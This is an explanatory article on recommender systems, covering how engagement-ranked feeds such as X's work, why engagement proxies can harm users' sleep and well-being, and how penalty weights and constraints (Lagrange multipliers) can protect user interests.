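# Regularisation terms that protect user interests in recommender systems

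## How a feed is ranked and what a regularisation term adds

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of an online service, such as posts in a social media feed, the next video, or a list of songs or news stories. A large platform usually runs several, including separate ones for the main feed, suggested accounts and advertisements. Most rank highest the items that the user is most likely to click, watch or reply to. A regularisation term changes that order to protect the user's interests. The designer picks something that users value but clicks don't measure, such as sleep, estimates how much each recommendation harms it, and subtracts that estimate from the recommendation's score.

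### From candidate items to a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that most large recommenders share, drawing on the knowledge of co-authors who work on such systems. The platform first removes items that break its moderation rules. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit this user at this moment. This step has to be fast, so it tends to let through too many items rather than too few. Ranking scores each candidate and selects the highest-scoring ones. Many systems then re-rank the leading items by comparing them with one another to vary the topics and sources, so that the user does not see several posts in a row about the same football match.

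The code that X (2026) has released for its For You feed, the one users see on opening the app, follows this outline closely. Candidates come from two places: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that a model retrieves because they fit the user's past behaviour. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts, muted keywords and blocked authors. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then takes in the user's history and estimates how likely the user is to perform each of a list of actions on each post. The user might like it, reply, share it or linger over it. The list also includes pressing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. One sum combines the estimates:

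score = c₁ × P(like) + c₂ × P(reply) + … + cₙ × P(report)

P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and the other probabilities are defined in the same way. The numbers c₁ to cₙ set how much each action counts, and are negative for unwelcome actions. Engineers call them weights, but "coefficients" avoids confusion with the weight in a regularisation term, which serves a different purpose.

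In August 2026 X published the coefficients themselves, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of that release, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Social Media Today put a copied link at about 20. The blog explains that each coefficient multiplies the estimated probability that one viewer will take an action, not a count of what other people have done. It is therefore wrong to claim, as people soon did, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are so rare that their probability is usually tiny, and only a very large coefficient lets it affect the order.

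X adjusts each post's summed score several times before showing the feed. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, and a third keeps 43.75 per cent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. A later step balances score against variety. X selects 50 posts but shows only 35, because some visibility checks run after ranking and the extra posts replace any that are removed.

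The platform also keeps adjusting the coefficients. Mick, an X user, tracked the coefficient for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the early December 2026 release. Over the same months, the coefficient for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the relative sizes of the coefficients affect the order of the posts, since doubling every coefficient would leave it unchanged. The "not interested" penalty fell from 86 to 79 times the coefficient for a like, but it grew relative to the coefficient for a copied link, which stayed at 20.

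Other recommenders have no such formula for an outsider to read. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide from a working group of recommender specialists, describes a design in which engineers assign a value to each kind of past behaviour, such as a like or a follow, and then train a neural network to predict the value of showing a new item. The engineers' judgement about what counts is then in the training data rather than in a formula.

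### Why platforms rank by engagement

Engagement is behaviour that a platform records and predicts, such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time. Stray and colleagues count such behaviour as engagement only if people think it correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. Engagement is therefore a measurable proxy for value, which nobody can measure directly.

Behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey responses or paid labels, and users produce it without anyone having to ask. Platforms can also learn what users value by surveying them or paying people to label content, but surveys reach a very small fraction of users and labelling is expensive. Behavioural data is also quick to collect. A click follows a recommendation within seconds, so a platform can try two versions of a feed on small groups of users and soon see which draws more clicks.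 How users adapt to a changed recommender, however, may take three to six months to show in full.

Moehring and colleagues point out that on a platform funded by advertising, more time and activity mean more advertising revenue. They also mean more data for targeting the advertisements. Product teams earn rewards for short-term gains in usage, and investors favour companies that can deliver large audiences. According to the disclosures the working group collected, TikTok's two key metrics are retention and time spent, and Facebook and Instagram predict how likely users are to tap, watch or otherwise respond.

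Engagement and revenue are not always closely linked. A subscription service earns no more when a customer watches for another hour. It needs customers to renew, and Stray and colleagues note that current designs do not handle such distant outcomes well. Even on services that depend on advertising, one recommender often picks the content and another picks the advertisements, each with its own goal.

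Engagement has known faults as a proxy. Time spent on an article can reflect interest, but if older people read more slowly, it will overstate their satisfaction. Strong reactions are also ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study of X, which found that the feed's ranking treats outrage as interest. Most recommenders therefore mix in other signals, such as the credibility of a source. A regularisation term is a more disciplined way to do this, because the designer specifies which interest the extra signal protects and how much engagement to give up for it.

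### The term and its three symbols

A recommender's policy is the rule by which it picks items, given what it knows of the user. At X the policy is the whole path from a user's history to the 35 posts on the screen, and a change to any coefficient changes the policy. The objective is the quantity that designers build the recommender to maximise. When that quantity is engagement alone, they look for the policy that brings the most of it. With a regularisation term, they look instead for the policy that will

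maximise E(π) − λR(π)

The Greek letter π (pi) stands for the policy. E(π) is expected engagement, the average the platform would get across users and visits if the recommender followed π, with each action weighted by its coefficient. R(π) is the damage the policy does to a protected interest, meaning something of value to users that the recommender must count besides engagement. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much engagement the designer will give up to reduce the damage by one unit. If λ is zero, the policy is chosen for engagement alone. A designer who thinks no amount of engagement could justify damage beyond a certain level can instead impose a constraint, which is a fixed limit on R.

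A man who watches videos in bed has told the app that he wants to be asleep by midnight. At half past twelve, the top two candidates are the next episode of a serial whose episodes all end on cliffhangers and a short film about baking bread. The episode ranks first on engagement alone. To protect his sleep, the regularisation term lowers the score of any video likely to keep him watching past the hour he chose. The episode loses more than the bread film does and may fall below it. If he is extremely keen on the serial, the episode can still rank first unless the term's weight is high. At four in the afternoon, the term subtracts nothing and both videos keep their usual places.

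The amount of engineering required depends on the kind of harm. Suppose harm and engagement both add up item by item, so that R is the sum of the harms of the items shown. The best policy then sorts candidates by s − λr, where s is a candidate's engagement score and r is its predicted harm. This adds one prediction and one subtraction to the ranking stage. In the design that trains a neural network on valued behaviour, engineers could make the same subtraction in the values they train it on.

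X's negative coefficients already have this form. According to X, they push down posts that the user would probably dislike. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* found a high weight on predicted negative feedback in an earlier formula, published when X was still Twitter, and welcomed it because users could improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. This can fairly be called a regularisation term, but it protects a narrow interest, since it covers only what users object to and take the trouble to flag. Someone who stays up late watching a video, for example, has little reason to press "not interested" on it.

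Other harms build up across many items. One diet video may not harm a person with an eating disorder, but an endless stream of them could. X's ranker cannot detect such a stream from the other posts in the batch, because its designers made each post's score independent of the other candidates. A term that protects against this accumulation has to act later, when the system compares items with one another, or take many visits into account. Stray and colleagues describe a 2021 method of the second type by Singh and colleagues. It ranks users by the share of "unhealthy" content in everything they saw over time, takes the most exposed group, and uses that group's average share as R. The penalty therefore depends on the most exposed users, whose exposure could be hidden in an average over all users. Singh and colleagues combined the method with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns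 from the results of whole sequences of choices, and the share of unhealthy items fell both for the most exposed users and on average. In 2022, most deployed recommenders still predicted only the user's immediate response to the next set of items.

### Statistical regularisation, moderation and interface changes

Statisticians first used "regularisation" for methods that reduce overfitting, which happens when a model with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, fits its training data so closely that it reproduces accidents of that data and predicts new cases badly. A common method is to minimise the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared parameters, which discourages extreme values. A term that protects users has a similar formula, with a main goal and an unwanted quantity weighted by λ, but it penalises effects on people. The statistical penalty improves the model's predictions,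 which is the main goal, so an engineer can find a good λ by testing the model on data held back from training. A term that protects users usually reduces engagement somewhat, and testing on held-back data cannot determine how many clicks to give up to protect users' sleep.

A recommender can contain both kinds of regularisation term. Its engineers may use the statistical kind to estimate more accurately who will like what, which would make the video app even better at picking the episode that keeps the man awake.

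Moderation decides whether an item may appear at all. The serial breaks no rule, so a moderator would leave it alone, and removing it would deprive everyone who watches it in the afternoon. The regularisation term keeps the item in the pool and lowers its score only for the users and at the times where it does harm. Removal and ranking are less separate in practice than the four stages suggest. X drops some posts after ranking them, and it applies stricter visibility rules to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that a follower may therefore see a post that X withholds from everyone else. Those rules still either show or withhold each post, whereas enough predicted engagement can outweigh a penalty.

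Designers can also leave the ranking alone and change the interface. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news service that wants its readers to see more political viewpoints. It could link to opposing articles beneath each story, or change the ranking so that those articles appear in the feed. For the man in bed, the interface change might be to turn off autoplay after midnight. He would have to choose to keep watching, but the app would still offer him the serial first.

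## Why maximising engagement can leave user interests unprotected

A man watching videos in bed wants to be entertained and to learn about bread, but he also wants to sleep and be fit for work the next day. The app records what he watches and for how long, but not how he feels the next morning. While the app is still bad at guessing his taste, better guesses may help him in all these ways, because he wastes less time on videos he dislikes. Once it guesses well, extra watching takes time from other things he wants, such as sleep, and engineers who judge the app by watch time will not see that loss.

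The argument rests on three premises: users value several things, engagement measures only some of them, and users' time and attention are limited. If all three hold, a recommender that pushes engagement far enough will eventually take time and attention away from the things users value that engagement doesn't measure.

### The incomplete-objective theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises this argument. It describes the world by L attributes, each valued by a person, who may be a user, a designer or a company. The person's utility, U, rises with each attribute, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from being maximised at once. The machine's objective covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the machine increases its value step by step until it can go no higher.

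"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares may add up to no more than 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer's objective counts only revenue and engagement quality.

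Suppose a chronological feed scores 1 on revenue, 1 on engagement quality, 7 on diversity and 7 on well-being. Utility, the sum of the scores, is 16, and their squares add up to the limit of 100. Engineers then raise the first two scores at the expense of the others. Utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four scores are 5. The objective keeps rising after that, and peaks when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than for the chronological feed, even though an engineer watching the objective would have seen steady progress throughout.

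Because of the squares in this example, pushing diversity below zero would free no more attention, so the damage stops there. In the general model, lowering an attribute that the objective omits always frees resources for the attributes it counts. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower one slightly, spend the freed resources on a counted attribute and score higher.

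Pushing an omitted attribute to its minimum does not always do serious harm, but it can leave the person arbitrarily worse off if two conditions hold. The first is that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). Diminishing returns are a natural reason for this, since the more there is of an attribute, the less utility comes from spending further resources on it. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Then for any level of utility, however low, there is a minimum for that attribute low enough that maximising the objective leaves the person below that level. This happens whichever attributes the designer counted and whatever method the machine uses to optimise.

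### Whether real platforms meet the conditions

Users have limited attention, and a batch of posts on X has only 35 places. Diminishing returns are also plausible. A fourth hour of video usually adds less pleasure than the first, while a fourth hour of lost sleep does more harm than the first.

It is more doubtful that maximising engagement can make users much worse off, because they can leave. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said that social media had addicted her as a child. He asked why people would keep using the product if they felt they were having a bad experience. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) also describes a 2020 Meta document that the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the court. According to the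 document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. Children are probably among the users least able to judge whether an app is harming them, so being able to leave may protect them least. It also does not protect people who never joined, whose well-being is part of the community's.

A user can also stay and push back by engaging less, though this places a burden on them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but uses a service that gains from longer listening. If livelier music keeps him listening twice as long as calm music does, he has to refuse it more than half the time before calm music becomes the better choice for the service.

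Advertisers also provide some protection. A company that finds its advertisement next to a violent video can withdraw its money, so the platform has a reason to consider an interest it had ignored. But advertisers don't see when a viewer loses sleep, and they gain from the extra hour of viewing. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the same jury that he could hardly imagine a case where putting safety first was bad for revenue, and that teenagers bring in less money than any other group. Fortune (2026) reported that Lanier answered with research showing that people who join young tend to stay longer, which makes them profitable later.

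The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises completely, which no recommender does. X's ranker, for example, only orders existing posts and can't search every possible feed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes a related theorem that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that proxy. Under a companion result, Goldilocks' law, some proxy specified with only a modest amount of information will leave people better off than they are now, provided the agent's capabilities are limited enough. An engagement-ranked feed might therefore serve users better than a chronological one today but worse after an upgrade, even if its objective stays the same.

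Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody revises the objective, but X keeps changing its coefficients. "Arbitrarily worse off" is therefore too strong for an adult who can stop using an imperfect recommender. The four-attribute example supports a weaker conclusion that is harder to dispute, that past some point more engagement can harm people more than it benefits them.

### Engagement driven by impulse

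Engagement can also be a poor measure of whether people want what they are watching. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform in their model has no advertisers to please and aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats behaviour as preference. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that behavioural data, especially in large volumes, disproportionately reflects fast emotional reactions, so a ranking model learns what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection.

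In the model of Kleinberg and his co-authors, a user watches one item after another. Each is worth v on average while the user's interest lasts, and takes time that the user could have spent on something worth W. After each item there is a probability q that the user still wants more. There is also a probability p that an item is "moreish", so that the user goes straight on to the next without stopping to decide. The authors call the impulsive side of the user system 1 and the reflective side system 2, and they treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. On average,

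items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first fraction in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those watched after the user had had enough. A user who expects the net value to be negative stays away, and both quantities are then zero. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the results are:

| Probability that an item is moreish (p) | Average items watched | Net value to the user |
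|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that sees only the middle column will mistake every step down to 0.8 for an improvement, and then suddenly lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is why the people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They prove that when a platform can vary only p, engagement peaks at the point where the user would be just as well off without the service. Users can limit their loss by leaving, but only after they have lost the whole benefit of the service. Even that limit depends on users being able to predict how a visit will affect them. The model also leaves out full addiction, in which past use changes how people feel both with the product and without it.

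Longer sessions can also be good for the user. Suppose no item is moreish and the platform finds content that holds the user's considered interest for longer, which raises q to 0.8. The average session is then five items long and worth 10. In the table, a session of the same average length is worth 1, and a platform can't distinguish the two cases from session length alone.

In the model, the most engaging content may not be the best for the user either because it is moreish or because it takes longer to deliver less. For example, a long series of instructional videos, where one short video would have done, keeps people watching without appealing to impulse. Moreish content is sometimes worth having, however. If gripping items are also better, so that v rises from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, a session is worth 5 instead of 4. A regularisation term that removed all moreish content would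 make this user worse off.

### Temptation and the user's alternatives

How much harm a recommendation does also depends on what the user would have done without it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two values for each user. Enrichment is what the user gets out of it, and temptation is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest

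choice score = a × enrichment + (1 − a) × temptation

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that is low for impulsive people. The options include one outside the platform, such as sleeping, studying or using another app. For the man in bed, with a = 0.25, the values might look like this:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Film about bread | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
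| Next episode of the serial | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 8 | 6 |

Suppose the user's alternative to watching is sleep, which is worth 8 to him. If the app offers only the bread film, he goes to sleep. If it also offers the serial, he watches that instead and gets only 2. The extra option therefore makes him worse off, which can't happen in a standard model of choice because people can ignore options they don't want. There is no limit to this harm if a bad enough item can also be tempting enough.

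The same episode helps him if his alternative is gambling. He would choose the gambling site over the bread film, but he would choose the serial over the gambling site, which raises his enrichment from 0 to 2. A penalty on tempting items would remove this benefit. The predicted harm r that a regularisation term subtracts from an item's score therefore depends on what the item displaces.

Recommending only worthy items doesn't work either, because users may never get around to them. One of the authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's old DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. Their recommender instead picks the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account the chance that the user accepts it and the value of what the user would do otherwise. To separate enrichment from temptation, they assume that people's ratings depend more on enrichment than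 their choices do. They would use short surveys to ask users what they would otherwise do.

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It also beat ranking by clicks or ratings in a test built on MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. But MovieLens does not record which films people were shown but did not choose, so the researchers simulated those choices using the choice rule above. The results are therefore good evidence that the method works if people follow that rule, but very little evidence that real people follow it. Anwar and colleagues also say that their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

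### The case for trusting engagement

One objection is that people mostly use what is good for them. In his testimony, Zuckerberg called it a "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable. Some evidence supports this. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a plain list of bestsellers did, although some gained much more than others. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, cites earlier findings that engagement is correlated with long-term retention, and argues that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare.

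Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement is a good guide when items are similar in value and not very moreish. If p never exceeds α and every item's value is within β of some typical value v₀, then the user loses at most 2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α) when the service maximises engagement, where T is the average session length on the feed that is best for the user. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 2, the loss is at most 0.56, on a session worth about 4. A service with this kind of content has little need for a regularisation term to correct for impulse.

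People also use things more when they can't stop. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that when Lanier put this to Zuckerberg, Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure how to answer and didn't think it applied. The jury later found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps, according to ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026), and both companies said they would appeal. Retention has the same ambiguity as time spent, since a subscriber may stay for a year out of pleasure or habit.

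A second reply is that overriding people's choices is paternalistic. Zuckerberg said this about removing Instagram's beauty filters, which experts hired by Meta had linked to body-image problems among girls. Meta's compromise was to let people use the filters but not to recommend them. A regularisation term is similarly mild, because the man in bed can still search for his serial. Anwar and colleagues argue that a recommender always serves one side of a divided user, so the designer can't avoid choosing which. They suggest letting users choose at the start between engagement ranking and the system they propose, and predict that users would always choose the latter. That prediction is too confident, since it assumes that users are divided, but a platform could easily test it.

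Other tests don't require a theory of the self. If engagement tracks value, people should report more satisfaction after longer sessions, including the longest ones. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The longest sessions are worth checking separately, because an average over all sessions can't reveal whether satisfaction still rises with length among them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a formal study of how proxies fail, recommends checking whether a proxy and the goal stay correlated as the proxy increases.

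Platforms can test whether people still want to watch by suggesting a break, since those who were only hooked are more likely to leave. A change that lengthens sessions but reduces the number of people who visit is a warning sign that engagement is not serving users. Another is autoplay that increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, which would suggest that people find gossip harder to stop watching. Platforms can also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare the answer with what they do. Regretted time is a poor measure to minimise, though, because it falls to zero when nobody visits. Field experiments that compare engagement ranking with users' stated preferences give more direct evidence of whether engagement serves users' interests.

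My own numbers aside, both views could be right about different content. Crisps and salad call for different hosts.

### What one added term leaves out

A regularisation term adds one more attribute to the objective. In the four-attribute example, giving diversity the same weight as revenue and engagement quality brings each of the three to about 5.8. Utility is then 17.3, compared with 14.1 without the term and 16 for the chronological feed, but community well-being still falls to zero.

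A term that protects sleep would have the same gap. The video app would lose some late-night viewing, and engineers still maximising engagement would have a reason to make up the loss elsewhere, perhaps by pushing the serial during working hours or showing angrier videos in the early evening. A higher λ gives sleep more weight relative to engagement, but it does not protect the man's work or his temper. The theorem applies to every objective that increases with the attributes it includes, whatever their relative weights, so changing λ cannot close the gap.

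Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the designer check the state of the world at regular intervals and either issue a new objective or switch the machine off. Each objective should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer was right to begin with the first two. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop.

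This procedure guarantees improvement only if the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces diversity only when doing so increases revenue or engagement quality. An inefficient system could destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe option would be to switch it off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. Alternatively, the designer could hold every attribute omitted from the objective at its current level. Any gain in the objective would then be a real gain, but the designer would have to protect many attributes that nobody has fully listed.

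Platforms do revise their objectives. Lee (2026) reports in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* that Zuckerberg said in a deposition that time spent was once a major goal at Meta, but that the company has focused on other metrics since about 2017. A revision helps only if the new objective counts the interest that the old one harmed, and the designer has to measure that interest at least roughly to identify it. Frequent changes are another obstacle, because engineers may change the ranking several more times before users have fully adapted to the first change.

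## Penalties, constraints and the meaning of the weight

A designer who has chosen an interest to protect still has to decide how strongly to protect it. With a penalty, engineers maximise E(π) − λR(π), which puts a price of λ on each unit of damage. With a constraint, they set a limit on damage instead and look for the policy that will

maximise E(π) subject to R(π) ≤ c

where c is the most damage the designer will accept. A penalty leaves the amount of damage open, and a constraint leaves open how much engagement the platform will lose.

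### From a price to a limit

Suppose the video app can fill each slot with one of three videos:

| Item | Engagement | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 0 |

With a penalty, A scores 10 − 8λ, B scores 8 − 3λ and C scores 5. Replacing A with B gives up 2 units of engagement to avoid 5 units of damage, which raises the score if each unit of damage counts for more than 0.4 units of engagement. Replacing B with C gives up 3 units of engagement to avoid 3 units of damage, which raises the score if each unit of damage counts for more than 1. The app therefore shows A when λ is below 0.4, B when it is between 0.4 and 1, and C when it is above 1.

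Now suppose the designer replaces the penalty with a cap of 4 on average damage. Showing only B would meet the cap and give engagement of 8. The app can do better by showing A in 20 per cent of slots and B in the rest. Average damage is then 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4, and average engagement is 8.4. If the designer tightened the cap to 3, the app would have to drop A and engagement would fall to 8. Lowering the cap by one unit therefore reduces engagement by 0.4, which is also the penalty weight at which the app switches from A to B.

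The two numbers agree because one expression, the Lagrangian, contains both problems:

L(π, λ) = E(π) − λ(R(π) − c)

It charges λ for every unit of damage above the cap and credits λ for every unit below it. Since λc is the same for every policy, whichever policy maximises L also maximises E − λR. Call that policy π* and suppose that its damage is exactly c. For any other policy π that respects the cap, R(π) − c is zero or negative, so

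E(π) ≤ L(π, λ) ≤ L(π*, λ) = E(π*)

No policy within the cap brings more engagement than π*, so the solution to the penalty problem also solves the constraint problem. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that this holds for any functions E and R and any set of options. He called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is correct, though it may not find any. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, added the case where the cap makes no difference. If λ is zero, damage may be anywhere below c, since the feed with the most engagement is already within the cap.

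The same inequality gives λ, the Lagrange multiplier, its meaning. If the designer moves the cap from c to c′, no policy that respects the new cap can bring more engagement than E(π*) + λ(c′ − c). Tightening the cap by one unit therefore costs at least λ, and loosening it by one unit gains at most λ. In the example, the multiplier depends on the cap as follows:

| Cap on average damage | Best feed | Average engagement | Multiplier |
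|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | All A | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 40% A, 60% B | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 20% A, 80% B | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 67% B, 33% C | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 33% B, 67% C | 6 | 1 |

At a cap of exactly 3, the best feed is all B. Any multiplier from 0.4 to 1 is consistent with that feed, because the last unit of protection lowered the main objective by 0.4 and the next would lower it by 1.

The multiplier alone is not quite enough to build the feed. At λ = 0.4, A and B both score 6.8, and so does every mixture of them, so only the cap determines that the feed should be 20 per cent A. The feed is all A at λ = 0.39 and all B at λ = 0.41. The jump would be smaller on a real platform, which has thousands of candidates with many combinations of engagement and damage.

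### When the content changes

A penalty and a cap that produce similar feeds can produce very different ones when the catalogue changes. Suppose λ is 0.7, so the app shows B, and a studio then releases a more gripping serial with engagement of 12 and damage of 8. The serial scores 12 − 5.6 = 6.4, against 5.9 for B, so the app shows it instead. Average damage rises from 3 to 8, although λ has not changed. With a cap of 4 on average damage, the new serial would get only 20 per cent of the slots, as A did.

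A fixed penalty therefore protects users less as the platform's engineers find more engaging material, which is part of their job. This is a good reason to prefer a cap when the harm is serious. But the cap now sacrifices 0.8 units of engagement for each unit of damage it prevents, twice as much as before, and if people watch the new serial because they love it, the cap may leave them worse off. A cap also gives the platform no reason to reduce damage below 4, whereas a penalty rewards every reduction.

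### Averages and single items

If we add a fourth video, D, with engagement of 6 and damage of 2, no value of λ selects it. D scores 6 − 2λ, which is less than B's score whenever λ is below 2 and less than C's whenever λ is above 0.5. Every λ meets at least one of those conditions.

A penalty never selects D because a mixture of B and C does better. Showing B in two-thirds of slots and C in one-third gives an average damage of 2, the same as D, but engagement of 7 instead of 6. On a chart of engagement against damage, D lies below the straight line from C to B. A penalty can select only points on the upper edge of the chart, where no mixture does better, and the same is true of a cap on average damage. Brooks and Geoffrion show that the best mixture needs at most one more item than there are caps, so with a single cap it needs at most two.

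Now suppose that no item may do more than 2 units of damage. This rules out A and B, however rarely the app would show them, and leaves D as the best permitted item, ahead of C by 6 to 5. Mixing items can't help, because the limit applies to each one separately, and a harmless film doesn't cancel out a harmful video. Everett's method can't find D, because no weight on damage makes it the top choice.

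Engineers can still enforce the rule with a penalty if they change what it measures. Suppose R counts only each item's damage above 2. Then R is 6 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The system then picks D whenever λ is above 2. The original penalty failed because it weighted all damage equally, counting the first unit of harm as much as the eighth.

The better kind of cap depends on how the harm arises. A limit on each item makes sense if a single video can give a child nightmares. If the harm is lost sleep, the limit needs to be on the total, because the man in bed could watch D all night without any one video exceeding a per-item limit.

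An average cap also allows the damage to be spread unevenly across users. The app can meet an average cap of 4 by showing everyone A in a fifth of their slots, or by showing a fifth of its users only A. If some people respond to A much more strongly than others, a policy that maximises engagement will tend to concentrate A on them, and they may be the people the designer most wanted to protect. Applying the cap to each user would prevent this.

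*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes a constraint that falls between limiting average damage and limiting damage in every case. The system keeps a running total of the damage in each sequence of choices and penalises each sequence that goes over the limit. Depending on the form of the penalty, this limits either the value at risk (a level that damage exceeds with only a small probability) or the conditional value at risk (the average damage in the worst cases). Singh and colleagues' method of penalising the "unhealthy" share of the most exposed users' feeds works much like a limit on the worst cases.

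### Why the weight needs units

If all the engagement scores are multiplied by 10, A's becomes 100, B's 80 and C's 50, and the items keep their order when ranked by engagement alone. But with λ still at 0.4, A now scores 100 − 3.2 = 96.8 and B scores 80 − 1.2 = 78.8, whereas before they were level. The thresholds at which the app switches items have risen from 0.4 and 1 to 4 and 10, so λ would have to be 4 to give the same protection as before.

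The weight λ is an exchange rate between engagement and damage, so its value can be interpreted only once the units of both are specified. If engagement is minutes of viewing and damage is minutes of lost sleep, λ = 0.4 means that the platform will give up 24 seconds of viewing to save a minute of sleep. People can then debate whether that is too little. X's ranking score has no such natural unit. Doubling all its coefficients would leave X's own ranking unchanged but halve the relative effect of any separate penalty subtracted from the score. A rule that prescribes a weight must therefore also fix the scales of engagement and damage.

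A cap is safer when the engagement scores change, but not when the damage scores do. With average damage limited to 4, the app still shows 20 per cent A after the engagement scores change, and the multiplier becomes 4. If engineers halve the damage scores instead, A's damage score falls to 4 and the app can stay within the cap while showing only A.

Weights can also stop having the intended effect even when the units stay the same. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranking system deployed at YouTube, with an algorithm to keep the trade-offs between its objectives stable. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that seemingly unrelated changes, such as giving a model new features or a new architecture, could push a secondary metric below the level YouTube wanted. The paper's system, Automated Constraint Targeting, keeps the required levels fixed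 and repeatedly recalculates the weights to meet them.

For a small fraction of requests, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidates in prominent positions and records how people respond. The software then tries many sets of weights on these pairs. For each set, it finds which video in each pair would rank higher and averages each metric over those videos. It chooses the smallest weights that keep every metric at or above its minimum, and repeats the process regularly, for example daily. A weight is zero when the ordinary ranking already meets the minimum, just as the multiplier is zero when a cap makes no difference.

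In a live test, the engineers used a version of the ranking model that they knew would reduce one secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.40 per cent with a fixed weight and by 2.25 per cent with recalculated weights. The smaller fall was still larger than the 0.8 per cent change that routine retraining typically causes. The system's estimates correlated fairly well (0.82) with the results of 100 past live tests. The result is strong evidence that fixed weights are fragile, but it is not evidence that YouTube protected anyone, because the paper describes the metric only as "a video property".

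### Training a recommender to respect a limit

Engineers who start from a cap don't know the multiplier in advance, because it depends on how users will respond to feeds they haven't yet seen. The usual solution is to adjust λ during training. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for quantities that must reach a minimum. For damage that must stay below a maximum, it becomes

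new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (measured damage − c))

where η (eta) is a small number that sets how fast λ moves. If damage is above the cap, its price goes up. If damage is below the cap, its price goes down, though never below zero.

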